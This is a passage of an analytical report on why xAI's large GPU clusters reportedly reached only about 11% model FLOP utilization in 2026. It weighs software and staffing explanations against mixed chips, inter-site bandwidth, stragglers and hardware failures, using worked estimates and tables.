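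Later in 2026, the number 550,000 also appeared as a count for Colossus 2 alone. Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* lists over 550,000 GPUs there, all of them GB200s and GB300s. Adding the 230,000 at Colossus 1 makes 780,000. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, implies the same total, because the planned 660,000 would bring the fleet to 1.44 million. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had computing power equivalent to 556,000 H100s in April. Mujtaba may have confused one of these figures near 550,000 with the number of H100s and H200s.

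H100s and H200s made up only about a quarter of the peak speed of the machines running in April, and Blackwell chips made up the rest. If the 11% was an average over the whole fleet, it depended mostly on how well xAI used its newest chips. In June SpaceX wrote that Colossus 2 was training its next models, including Grok 5. By then xAI had leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so the statement does not prove that Colossus 2 was already doing most of the training in March, but it is a reason not to assume that the 11% came from Colossus 1.

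### What SpaceX told investors

In its registration statement, which appeared about two months after the memo, SpaceX presented computing as one of its main strengths. SpaceX said xAI was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", where "coherent" means that the chips can work together as one system. However, the gigawatt was the total for both complexes. The two clusters that SpaceX described as online at Colossus 2 totalled 430 megawatts.

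SpaceX measures its capacity as "Nameplate Compute Draw", the total rated power of all the GPUs in its data centres. The figure leaves out cooling, lighting and losses in power distribution. SpaceX states that it does not represent "actual power consumption or utilization", so an idle GPU counts as much as one that is training a model.

Neither SpaceX's overview of its AI business nor its list of key business metrics gives a utilization rate, so those parts show how much hardware xAI had but not how much training it got from that hardware. SpaceX named higher throughput from a cluster as one way to lower the cost of running AI, but its evidence for having lower costs than its rivals was about how quickly and cheaply it could build.

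An earlier draft of the filing put building costs for the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. The version of 1 June says only that costs were considerably below the benchmark. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the 430 megawatts would have cost about $1.2 billion, which suggests a saving of some $3.5 billion. But Epoch AI estimates the total capital cost of Colossus 2 in April at $18.6 billion, most of which would have gone on chips and other equipment. If a company gets only about a quarter of the normal amount of training from chips worth that much, it loses more than it saves on cheap buildings.

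A record of the electricity xAI used would not establish its MFU, because GPUs also draw power while waiting. Epoch AI notes that large AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. That percentage is far above any company's MFU.

### Capacity after the memo

SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts by the end of June and expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). The June figure agrees with the GPU counts, because 780,000 GPUs at the power ratings used above would need 1.4 gigawatts. The total reached 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

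In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site at New Carlisle. At the end of the month, Epoch AI raised the figure to 1,246 megawatts and ranked Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI may have been catching up with earlier construction, so xAI did not necessarily add the 300 megawatts in those few weeks.

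| Date | SpaceX, all its data centres | Epoch AI, Colossus 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|
| End of March or early April | 1.0 gigawatt | 0.83 gigawatts |
| June | 1.4 gigawatts | 1.29 gigawatts |
| End of September | 1.7 gigawatts | no new estimate |
| End of November | no new total | 1.59 gigawatts |

Epoch AI's figure of 1,246 megawatts covers only Colossus 2, which explains most of the gap between it and SpaceX's 1.7 gigawatts. Adding the 340 megawatts at Colossus 1 brings Epoch AI's total to 1.59 gigawatts. The remaining difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could plausibly have had from 890 to 1,740 megawatts. SpaceX also counts chips as soon as it has installed them, while Epoch AI often judges capacity by the cooling equipment it can see. This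 may explain why SpaceX's totals were higher in spring and summer too.

Cooling does not explain the gap, because SpaceX's total also leaves cooling out. For companies other than the largest cloud providers, Epoch AI usually estimates a whole facility's power needs by multiplying the power used for computing by 1.4. For Colossus 2 this gives 1.74 gigawatts, which is almost the same as SpaceX's total, but only by coincidence.

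SpaceX was planning for much more capacity. In November, *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction at several sites, and SpaceX had raised its own estimate for 2027 to about 13 gigawatts. If most of the 660,000 GPUs that Morales reported for 2026 are GB300s, they would need about 1.3 gigawatts for computing alone. SpaceX was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring them fully online, so some of the new chips may have to wait for electricity.

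## The case that software and staffing were at fault

xAI brought its second cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB300s, online in 64 days. Tuning software for such chips takes longer. Nvidia reports that in six months, mainly by improving software, its engineers made the same GB300 system train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size 1.5 times as fast. If the chips' own designer needed half a year to find that speed, a customer could easily run new machines far below their potential for months.

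The argument against xAI's software starts from the fact that the company installed chips faster than it could write software to use them, and lost many of the people who might have written it. SpaceX told investors in August 2026 that its computing capacity had grown from 400 megawatts in mid-2025 to 1 gigawatt at the end of March 2026, a 2.5-fold increase in the nine months before the memo. The new chips were Blackwells, which need different code from H100s.

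### How a training stack divides a model

A training stack is the software that divides a model among GPUs, moves data between them and recovers from failures. Large models have to be divided because they do not fit on one GPU. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 300 billion parameters needs 600 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80. Training also needs memory for activations and for records of how each parameter has been changing. Engineers can split the data, layers, matrices or experts, and large runs usually combine several of these methods.

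Splitting the data is the simplest method. Each group of GPUs has a full copy of the model, and the groups combine their results after every batch. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so a good software stack sends the results for the last layers while the GPUs are still working on the earlier ones. A poor stack sends everything after the backward pass ends, so if the arithmetic takes three seconds and the exchange takes one, the GPUs spend a quarter of every cycle waiting.

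This gets harder as the number of GPUs grows. Engineers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely without wasting data, so each GPU gets a smaller part of it, while the exchange takes at least as long as before. In Costello's example of 256,000 GPUs, even a very large batch of 64 million tokens leaves only about 256 tokens per GPU. A software stack that ran well on 20,000 GPUs could therefore run badly on 200,000 even if it had no bugs.

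Splitting the layers turns the GPUs into an assembly line, or pipeline. The first stage holds the first few layers and passes its results to the second stage, which holds the next few. To keep the stages busy, the stack cuts each batch into micro-batches. Suppose there are 16 stages and 32 micro-batches, and each stage takes one unit of time per micro-batch. Stage 16 has nothing to do for the first 15 units, because the first micro-batch has not reached it yet. Stage 1 finishes the last micro-batch after 32 units, but stage 16 finishes it only after 47. Every stage works for 32 of the 47 units and waits for 15, so the idle share is 15/47, or about 32%. The backward pass repeats the pattern in the opposite direction and loses the same share. In general:

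Idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (micro-batches + stages − 1)

With 128 micro-batches, the idle share would fall to 15/143, or about 10%. But if the batch stays the same size, each micro-batch is then a quarter as large, and small matrix multiplications use the chip poorly. Engineers can also give each GPU several thin slices from different parts of the model instead of one thick block. Four slices per GPU also bring the idle share down to about 10%, but require about four times as many transfers between stages. The stages also need equal amounts of work, because if one has 25% more than the others, they all wait for it on every micro-batch.

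When matrices are split, several GPUs share a single multiplication and must combine their partial results before the layer can continue. This traffic holds up the arithmetic, so engineers try to keep each group of GPUs inside one server or rack, where the links are fastest. Costello describes a mistake that common frameworks encourage. When eight GPUs share a layer, each receives the complete result and sends all of it to the next stage. If each GPU sent only its own eighth and the next stage put the pieces together, the stages would exchange an eighth as much data.

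Splitting the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across too few GPUs can leave the GPUs waiting on memory. Before a GPU can use an expert, it has to read the expert's parameters, which Costello estimates takes as long as the arithmetic for about 256 tokens. In his example, each GPU handles 128 tokens at a time and each expert receives one token in 32, so a single GPU has only four tokens for each expert. Pooling tokens from all 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack gives the expert 288, which is enough, but pooling them from the eight GPUs in an H100 server gives it only 32, leaving the matrix circuits idle about seven eighths of the time. If xAI had moved to Blackwell racks but kept its expert groups at eight GPUs, this alone could have produced a very low MFU.

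### Waiting, loading and saving

A GPU can calculate and communicate at the same time, but only if the software has arithmetic ready for it. Each matrix needs two multiplications in the backward pass. One produces the error for the previous layer and is urgent. The other produces the changes to the matrix's own parameters, which the GPUs do not need until the end of the batch. If the software does both straight away, the GPU has no arithmetic left to do while it waits for the network. Costello recommends postponing the second multiplication until that wait, and puts the benefit at 5%.

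The GPU also runs many small operations between the multiplications, such as rescaling a layer's output. If the stack runs them separately, the GPU reads the same data from memory and writes it back each time. Combining them into one step avoids most of these reads and writes, which Costello estimates would add another 10%.

Data loading is unlikely to be the main cause of low efficiency when a model trains on text. Lockwood points out that training does so much arithmetic for each piece of data that engineers can easily load more data while the GPUs compute. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s at an MFU of 40%, the run processed 22 million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 88 megabytes per second for the entire cluster, which a laptop's drive could supply. Images and video are much larger, and GPUs can sit idle if the training stack decodes them during the run with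 too few CPUs.

Checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run can resume, take more time. If the GPUs stop for three minutes to save one after every 30 minutes of training, they are idle 9% of the time. A better software stack copies the data into the servers' ordinary memory within seconds and writes it to storage while training continues. Saving less often reduces the pauses, but the run then has to repeat more work after a failure.

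In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) planned to spend half an hour on starting a training run and about an hour on keeping it going. The first part included loading Python software from a shared file system, which can be slow when thousands of machines request the same files at once. Such delays, like checkpoint pauses, would lower xAI's figure only if xAI counted all the elapsed time.

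Several moderate losses can produce a figure as low as xAI's, because they multiply. The percentages below are invented, except for the 68%, which comes from the pipeline example.

| | Well-tuned stack | Weak stack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of matrix multiplications, as a share of peak | 75% | 55% |
| Share of computing time spent on them | 75% | 50% |
| Time left after pipeline gaps | 90% | 68% |
| Time left after waiting for the network | 85% | 60% |
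| Resulting MFU | 43% | 11% |

The weak stack is worse on every line, but never by more than a third. A capable team in a hurry could plausibly end up with such a stack. But to an outsider, a network fault that made the GPUs wait would look the same as software that failed to hide the wait.

### Why code for Hopper needs reworking for Blackwell

H100s and H200s belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Most ordinary GPU code runs on Blackwell once recompiled, but the fastest code does not. Developers write small programs called kernels for the operations that take the most time, and a Hopper kernel gets its speed from matrix instructions that Blackwell's data-centre chips do not have. Blackwell's replacements keep their running totals in a new memory next to the matrix circuits, so engineers have to redesign how the kernel moves data. Nvidia supplies ready-made kernels for common operations,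 but a developer with its own kernels has to rewrite them or accept a slower substitute.

Blackwell also sped up some operations more than others. Suppose a run has an MFU of 40% on H100s and spends half its time on matrix multiplication. GB200s do the multiplications 2.5 times as fast, which cuts that half to a fifth of the original time. If everything else takes as long as before, the run takes 70% of its former time. It is then 1.43 times as fast on chips with 2.5 times the peak speed, so its MFU falls to about 23%. The true fall should be smaller, since Blackwell's memory and links are also faster. But some work, such as calculating the exponentials in attention, sped up little, so engineers have to find new ways to run it at the same time as the multiplications.

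The machines around the chips also differ. A fast group now contains 72 GPUs instead of eight, which changes the best way to split matrices and experts across them. The CPUs in GB200 and GB300 racks use Arm designs, while H100 servers generally use x86 CPUs from Intel or AMD, so engineers also have to rebuild and test the supporting software.

Every xAI competitor that bought Blackwell chips faced the same work. Reflection's steady 21% on GB300s suggests that the move to a new chip generation could explain much of the gap between 40% and 11%, but that a competent team could get well above 11%.

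### What is known of xAI's stack

xAI wrote its own training software from the beginning. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company described a stack based on Kubernetes, Rust and JAX. Kubernetes assigns programs to machines and restarts them if they fail. Rust is a programming language that prevents many common errors. JAX is a framework from Google in which researchers describe a model in Python, and a compiler called XLA turns that description into instructions for the chips.

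xAI's engineers compared a training run to a freight train that one derailed car can drag off the tracks. They wrote that their software automatically identified and handled every type of failure and maintained "a high Model Flop Utilization", but gave no number. In its 2024 announcement of Grok-1.5, xAI added that the software ejected faulty machines from a job, and that engineers had optimised checkpoints, data loading and restarts.

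Job listings from later years describe a similar stack. xAI's *Hardcore Engineer*, for a position in pre-training infrastructure, names JAX and XLA, Nvidia's communication library and two ways of writing GPU kernels. It also lists experience with splitting models by layer and by matrix. SpaceXSI's *Software Engineer*, for the compute infrastructure team, covers tuning kernels and removing bottlenecks in memory, networks and file systems. For pre-training candidates, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* lists experience in making training more efficient. It first appeared on 15 April 2026, soon after the memo, but is weak evidence of a new priority because the infrastructure listing already included optimising GPU utilization among the duties.

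xAI clearly knew the standard techniques, and it had been developing this software for more than two years. If the stack was immature in spring 2026, it was immature for Blackwell chips and for runs of a new size. Kubernetes is not a sign of inexperience either. Lockwood writes that some AI developers use it and others use Slurm, a job scheduler common on scientific supercomputers.

JAX may have been a more serious handicap. Google developed it with its own AI chips in mind, while many developers who train on Nvidia GPUs use PyTorch. Nvidia improves both frameworks, but a company that uses JAX on Nvidia GPUs has fewer others to find problems before it does. In a post copied in PulseAugur's *xAI's Grok framework replaces NVIDIA JAX GPUs for major customer*, SemiAnalysis called xAI the biggest customer for JAX on Nvidia GPUs. If so, xAI depended more than most developers on its own engineers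 to make the framework fast, and those engineers were harder to replace.

### Musk's rewrite in C

In late May 2026, Musk announced on X that SpaceX had almost finished the first version of its own training stack, written in C, a language that gives programmers close control of the machine. He wrote that the stack would exactly match a cluster of 220,000 GB300s, make heavy use of pipelines, and could be "over an order of magnitude" faster than JAX in large training runs. Costello and a Hacker News thread reproduce the post in the same words.

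Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) adds that the stack contained a little C++ and that Musk intended the stack for Grok 5. A second program in C would later run finished models and support reinforcement learning. The cluster of 220,000 GB300s is probably the phase of Colossus 2 that Epoch AI judged to be in place by mid-June, since the site had only 110,000 of those chips in April.

Replacing Python with C would not in itself make the GPUs much faster, because Python doesn't do the heavy computation. XLA turns the researchers' program into GPU instructions before the arithmetic begins. Engineers would gain by deciding themselves when each transfer and calculation happens and where the data sits in memory, instead of leaving that to a general compiler. Costello recommends this approach but warns that it makes the code fragile and hard to change for experiments. That is a drawback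 for a company still deciding how to build its next model.

Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* acknowledges that some large training efforts seem to have gained a lot from low-level control. Google's approach lets engineers write specialised kernels while keeping the convenience of a framework. xAI could perhaps have fixed the slowest parts of its stack in a similar way and kept the rest.

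A tenfold gain from 11% is impossible if the model, the chips and the number format stay the same, because it would require an MFU of 110%.

| MFU after the rewrite | What it would mean | Gain over 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | the level most rivals find hard to pass | 3.6 times |
| 55% | ByteDance's result with a dense model in 2024 | 5 times |
| 80% | the estimated limit for pure matrix multiplication on an H100 | 7.3 times |
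| 100% | the theoretical peak | 9.1 times |

Costello noticed the same problem and concluded that xAI's MFU must have been below 8%, since a tenfold gain from there would already reach 80%. But that treats Musk's "potential" improvement as a measured one. Musk may have been comparing the new stack with JAX on all 220,000 GPUs, where JAX's MFU could have been well below 11%. Or the new stack may use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If the 11% was relative to the 16-bit peak, ten times that speed would be 55% of the 8-bit peak. That is possible in principle, but much of the gain would then come from the number format. A threefold or fourfold gain is more reasonable to hope for, and would still be very large.

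SemiAnalysis wrote that xAI's JAX stack "reportedly" had an MFU below 10%. This may not independently confirm the 11%, because SemiAnalysis was reacting to Musk's announcement and did not identify a source. It could have worked out a figure below 10% from the tenfold claim, as Costello did.

The rewrite is still some of the best evidence for the software explanation. Musk had access to xAI's internal figures, and a company that blamed its cables or its mix of chips would have little reason to replace its training software. The announcement also came near the end of the two months in which Nicolls had planned to improve training. But SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and a promise of tenfold faster training would have appealed to investors.

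It is unclear how far the replacement went. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a 15 July job listing for reinforcement learning work, still included JAX among the desired skills. In prepared remarks to investors on 4 August, SpaceX's executives described the company's growing computing capacity but did not mention the new stack or give a utilization figure.

### Departures and reorganisations

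xAI's founding team had 12 members, including Musk, and three had left before 2026. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, went to OpenAI in mid-2024. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, and Igor Babuschkin left that August to start an investment firm. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted six departures by 11 February 2026. Business Insider reported in April that eight co-founders had left since January.

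| Co-founder | Position or background in news reports | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Yang | previously at Microsoft | January 2026 |
| Tony Wu | led the reasoning team | 9 February |
| Jimmy Ba | led research and safety | 10 February |
| Zihang Dai | researcher | by mid-March |
| Guodong Zhang | engineer | by mid-March |
| Toby Pohlen | helped lead Macrohard, a project for AI that operates computers | by early April |
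| Manuel Kroiss | led Grok Code | by early April |
| Ross Nordeen | one of Musk's closest deputies | by early April |

Including the three earlier departures, 11 founders had left by the time Nicolls wrote his memo, and only Musk remained. The Next Web's March article *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* gives the number of departures as six in one place and ten in another.

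Nolan found that at least six more researchers left in the few weeks before 11 February. Business Insider reported that xAI had shed dozens of employees since February, with cuts to the teams for image and video generation, Macrohard and recruiting. Musk first reorganised the company that month, after the merger, and at times had dozens of people reporting directly to him. The April memo, which put new people in charge of pre-training and compute infrastructure, was at least the second reorganisation in about two months.

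Tesla and SpaceX engineers came to xAI's Palo Alto office to help with the changes. According to The Next Web, executives from the two companies audited teams and looked for underperformers, while insiders blamed the departures on burnout and Musk's management style. xAI also hired from Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and Musk said the company was reconsidering candidates it had turned down.

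In March, Musk wrote that the first attempt at building xAI had gone wrong and that the company was starting again from its foundations. Supporters of the staffing explanation can read this as an admission that the technical groundwork was poor. But The Next Web links the remark to Grok's weakness at coding, which Musk acknowledged the same week. His published wording could refer to the company's teams, its products or its training software.

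Losing experienced people could lower utilization even if they left good code behind. Much of what engineers need to know to run a large training job is which settings work with which model and why earlier attempts failed. At Nvidia, one forgotten debugging option cut a job's MFU by more than half. A team that has lost its veterans may take longer to find a fault like that, and engineers who are preparing for an audit or learning a new role have less time to look for it.

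Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues in TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) that Musk's treatment of the previous team will make it very difficult to hire top AI researchers. LeCun runs a competing AI company, and his prediction is more about later recruitment than about that spring's training runs.

### How well the explanation fits

The timing is consistent with problems in software and staffing. Two clusters of a new type of chip started running between October 2025 and April 2026, eight co-founders left between January and early April, and the 11% figure comes from the end of that period. The Information also reported that xAI has a reputation for setting up its GPUs as Nvidia recommends. If the hardware followed a standard design, the fault is more likely to be in xAI's own code.

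Departures do not slow down software that already works. A program that reached 35% efficiency on H100s in December would still reach 35% on the same H100s in March, regardless of who had resigned. Losing staff could matter only where the work was changing, through new chips, larger runs or a new model design, so departures alone would explain very little.

There is also no earlier figure for comparison. xAI's claim of a high MFU dates from 2023, gives no number, and describes a much smaller operation. If utilization was already 11% in the autumn of 2025, the departures of 2026 could not have caused it, but if it was 30% then and fell as people left, the case for staffing would be much stronger. A chart of monthly MFU for each cluster would do much to answer the question, but SpaceX has not published one.

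Poor progress could equally have driven people out. Nolan mentions reports of internal tension over technical demands and the pace of product development, and Musk's auditors were looking for weak performers. Someone in charge of a slow system might resign in frustration or be fired for it. Other departures may have been unrelated to computing. Yang left for health reasons, and the merger gave everyone an occasion to reconsider staying. Kosic, the co-founder whose reported job was closest to the training machines, left before Colossus 1 opened.

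Some articles state the cause more confidently than the evidence allows. Digital Citizen's *xAI reportedly uses only a small part* attributes the 11% to a network and software stack less mature than those of xAI's rivals, with bottlenecks in moving data, but cites no document or named engineer for this diagnosis. To confirm it, xAI would have to measure how much of a typical training cycle goes to matrix multiplication, other operations, pipeline gaps and waiting for the network. Nicolls may have had such measurements when he promised an improvement within two months. That deadline suggests he thought the main problems could be fixed in software, since xAI could hardly have replaced its chips or rebuilt its network in that time.

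## The case that mixed chips, distance and breakdowns were at fault

Two widely repeated accounts attribute xAI's low training efficiency to its machines rather than its code. Better software can do little about a power cut or a slow connection between two sites. Both accounts appeared after xAI leased Colossus 1, its first supercomputer, to Anthropic in May 2026, and both were mainly attempts to explain why a company short of good models would lease it to a rival.

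The earlier account is an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, which YK Research dates to 8 May. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Colossus 1 combined about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s because xAI installed whatever Nvidia could supply at the time. The GB200s finished their part of each training step first, then waited for the slower chips. Tom's Hardware presents the 11% figure as the result.

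Bloomberg published the other account on 12 June. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) reports that Musk's company had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as one cluster. People familiar with the matter said that the company ran into delays (latency) when it connected Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away. Ageing network equipment and the mix of chips at Colossus 1 made the delays worse. The other two sites, which Ludlow calls Colossus 2 and 3, used Blackwell chips more uniformly. SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

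Ludlow gives no utilization figure and does not mention the memo, so his article is evidence of hardware trouble at xAI but not of what caused the 11%. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, went further than Ludlow and wrote that xAI could not make the facility work for its own models. Ludlow's sources described difficulties in developing and running Grok there, and a decision that the site would be worth more to other companies.

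### How one slow chip delays the rest

In synchronised training, each step takes as long as the slowest GPU. Suppose 100,000 identical GPUs each take three seconds to process their share of a batch, and one of them overheats and drops to 80% of its normal speed. Every step now takes 3.75 seconds, and the whole run loses 20% of its speed, as much as if 20,000 GPUs were idle. Engineers call a GPU that slows down the others in this way a straggler.

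Stragglers delay larger runs more often. If each GPU has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stalling during a given step, a run on 1,000 GPUs stalls in about 1% of its steps, and a run on 100,000 GPUs stalls in 63% of them.

Adding chips makes it more likely that one of them is slow, but the run still goes at roughly the speed of the slowest, so Tom's Hardware is wrong to call the effect "exponential" at 220,000 chips. For a run's MFU to fall from 40% to 11% this way, some GPU would have to work at about a quarter of its normal speed in every step. Engineers can find a chip that slow by timing each GPU before the GPUs exchange results, and xAI wrote in 2024 that its software ejected faulty machines from a job. Brief stalls that move from one machine to another are much harder to trace, and they could plausibly have slowed xAI's training somewhat.

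### What the mix of chips could cost

Mirae's three types of chip have only two speeds, because the H200 is an H100 with more memory. The 200,000 Hopper chips have a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second each, and the 20,000 GB200s have about 2,500 trillion. Their combined peak is:

200,000 × 989 trillion + 20,000 × 2,500 trillion = 2.48 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

Now suppose xAI put all of them in one run and gave every chip the same amount of work. The GB200s would then achieve no more than the Hopper chips, and the most the cluster could do would be:

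220,000 × 989 trillion = 2.18 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

That is 12% below the combined peak. A run that would otherwise have reached 40% would reach 35%.

Colossus 1 probably had 30,000 GB200s rather than 20,000, which raises the loss to 17%. Epoch AI's estimate of 276,000 H100-equivalents for the site gives the same loss, since 230,000 chips running at H100 speed would deliver 83% of that capacity.

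The loss grows with the share of fast chips, so it would have been much larger in a run that also included Colossus 2.

| Chips in one run, all given equal work | Peak speed lost | What an MFU of 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 Hopper, 20,000 Blackwell (Mirae's count) | 12% | 35% |
| 200,000 Hopper, 30,000 Blackwell (Colossus 1) | 17% | 33% |
| 200,000 Hopper, 250,000 Blackwell (both complexes in April) | 46% | 22% |
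| A few Hopper, the rest Blackwell (worst case) | 60% | 16% |

An H100 has about 40% of a GB200's peak speed, so no mixture of the two can lower a run's efficiency from 40% to below about 16%. The third case is the closest to the plan Ludlow describes, and mixing chips would substantially reduce efficiency there. But xAI could have avoided most of that loss by leaving out the Hopper chips. The 250,000 Blackwell chips alone would train about 40% faster than all 450,000 chips running in step.

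Ludlow's sources also mentioned "some older accelerators" at Colossus 1, which do not appear in the counts by Mirae, SemiAnalysis or Epoch AI. If these were A100s, from Nvidia's Ampere generation, each had a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second. If a run combined a few of them with 220,000 newer chips and gave every chip equal work, efficiency would fall from 40% to 11%. That matches xAI's figure, but almost certainly by coincidence, because any engineer who noticed the problem could fix it by removing the few old chips.

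Engineers can also give faster chips more work. If each Hopper chip gets two pieces of text per step and each GB200 gets five, they finish at about the same time. The software then has to weight the results by the amount of text behind them, and GPUs that share a single matrix should still be of the same type. It is easier to give the GB200s a separate job, such as training a smaller model or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. xAI had 200,000 Hopper chips at Colossus 1 before the first GB200s arrived there in July 2025, and it did not have to combine the two afterwards.

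A mixed fleet has another drawback, which the table leaves out. Tom's Hardware notes that xAI can tune its software for one generation of chips at Colossus 2. At Colossus 1, the same engineers had to maintain fast code for two. This extra work probably reduced efficiency more than waiting did, but it is a reason the software was weak, not a hardware limit.

The explanation also depends on where xAI was training. Mirae itself wrote that xAI had already moved its core training entirely to Colossus 2. By 20 May, SpaceX's filing described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The date of the move is unknown, so xAI may have moved before the weeks that the 11% figure covers.

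Colossus 2 also mixed chips. Its GB200s and GB300s have the same peak 16-bit speed, but a table in *AI모델이 말하는 병목의 미래* (2026), a report by the South Korean broker DS투자증권, lists a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GB200 and 800 for each GB300. In a run across both clusters, the GB200s' slower connections would limit how fast the GPUs could exchange results over the network. This would slow training only to the extent that the software failed to run the exchange and the arithmetic at the same time.

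### Ten miles of fibre

Distance alone can't have slowed xAI's training much. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it covers ten miles, or 16 kilometres, in 80 microseconds. Real cables take longer routes, but a training step usually lasts seconds. Even a hundred consecutive round trips would take only 16 milliseconds, or about half a percent of a three-second step.

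Ludlow's "latency issues" must therefore have come mostly from something else, and his own explanation points to older links and lower bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry per second). Suppose two sites train the same 300-billion-parameter model on different data. After every batch, each site adds up its results and sends the total to the other. At two bytes per parameter, that is 600 gigabytes in each direction. A single connection of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second, so it needs 12 seconds.

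The next table assumes that each step takes three seconds, that MFU would be 40% without any waiting, and that the software cannot calculate and exchange results at the same time.

| Connections between the sites | Time to exchange results | Resulting MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 seconds | 8% |
| 2 | 6 seconds | 13% |
| 12 | 1 second | 30% |
| 60 | 0.2 seconds | 38% |

Too little bandwidth between sites could easily make training efficiency as low as xAI's. But sixty connections is not many for a company whose H100s each have their own 400-gigabit connection. A very large mixture-of-experts model would need more, because the sites must exchange results for all its parameters, not only the active ones. A model with 3 trillion total parameters would need ten times as many connections to achieve the same times.

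Congestion can reduce a link's effective capacity well below its rated capacity. When a switch starts to run out of memory, it signals the sender to pause. Over 16 kilometres, the signal takes 80 microseconds to arrive, and the data already on its way takes another 80 to finish arriving. On a 400-gigabit connection, that adds up to 8 megabytes the switch has to store. Switches designed for a single building, where signals arrive almost at once, may not have enough memory to store that much for every connection. If they run out, they drop data, and the GPUs wait while the sender transmits it again, so distance can delay them by more than the travel time of light.

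xAI opened Colossus 1 in September 2024, so the site's "ageing" network was less than two years old when Nicolls wrote his memo. But its 400-gigabit connections were already half as fast as those of the GB300s at Colossus 2.

A training run can span two sites only if engineers divide the work in a suitable way. Splitting the data between the sites works best over a long link, because they need to exchange results only once per batch. Some methods let each site train alone for many batches before combining the results, although the model may then learn a little less from the same data.

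Splitting the layers could also work. One site would hold the first half of the model and send its intermediate results to the other. If the model represents each token with 16,384 two-byte numbers and the run processes 22 million tokens per second, the sites would need to exchange about 720 gigabytes per second in each direction, which would require 15 connections. The extra 80 microseconds would add little to the gaps a pipeline already has.

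GPUs that share a matrix could not be at different sites. They combine partial results several times in every layer, often within a thousandth of a second, so an 80-microsecond delay each time would add up quickly. They also exchange far more data. By DS투자증권's figures, a GPU in a GB200 rack can send about 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack, 18 times as much as its network connection can carry. Splitting the experts across sites would be nearly as bad, because tokens would have to travel to the experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer.

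Reinforcement learning places much lighter demands on the link between sites. Colossus 1 could have generated the attempts while Colossus 2 updated the model. Colossus 1 would have sent only text and scores, and Colossus 2 would occasionally have sent back an updated copy of the model, which would take 12 seconds over a single connection in the example above. xAI therefore had uses for Colossus 1 that did not require joining the two complexes into one training cluster.

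Other developers do train across data centres. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues called Google a "master of multi-datacenter-training". In the same passage, they described Colossus 1, which already had both Hopper and Blackwell chips, as the largest working single cluster outside Google. Their praise shows that specialists did not see distance or mixed chips as a fatal flaw half a year before the memo, though they were judging the site's size, not the speed of a particular run.

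xAI may never have trained a model across all the sites. Ludlow writes that the company "had planned" to do so and had trouble when it connected them. If his Colossus 3 is the second building that Epoch AI includes in Colossus 2, it could not have contributed to the 11%, because builders were only starting work on its coolers on 6 April. Test runs between Colossus 1 and the first Colossus 2 building could have lowered the average only if they used a large share of xAI's chips for much of the time.

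His account does cast further doubt on SpaceX's description of its two complexes as one "coherent" training cluster.

### Breakdowns and lost time

A chip or cable that fails completely usually stops the run until engineers replace the machine and load the last checkpoint, so every failure lowers goodput.

Meta published the best-known figures on interruptions in its 2024 report on Llama 3. Over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the training run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused more than three quarters of them. The rate per GPU was low, at one interruption in nearly six years. But at the same rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour, and one on 220,000 about every 14 minutes.

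Meta still kept more than 90% of its time for effective training. With an interruption every three hours, it lost no more than about 18 minutes to each one on average. An 18-minute recovery would be too slow for a much larger run. If 100,000 GPUs worked for half an hour between interruptions and then lost 18 minutes, goodput would be 63%, and an MFU of 40% would fall to 25% with the lost time included. With a five-minute recovery, goodput would be 86%.

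Size therefore does not explain a very low figure unless recovery is also very slow. Interruptions on 100,000 GPUs would cut 40% to 11% only if each one wasted nearly 80 minutes. The calculation also assumes that all the GPUs work on a single run. If a company splits them among ten separate jobs, a failure usually stops only one job.

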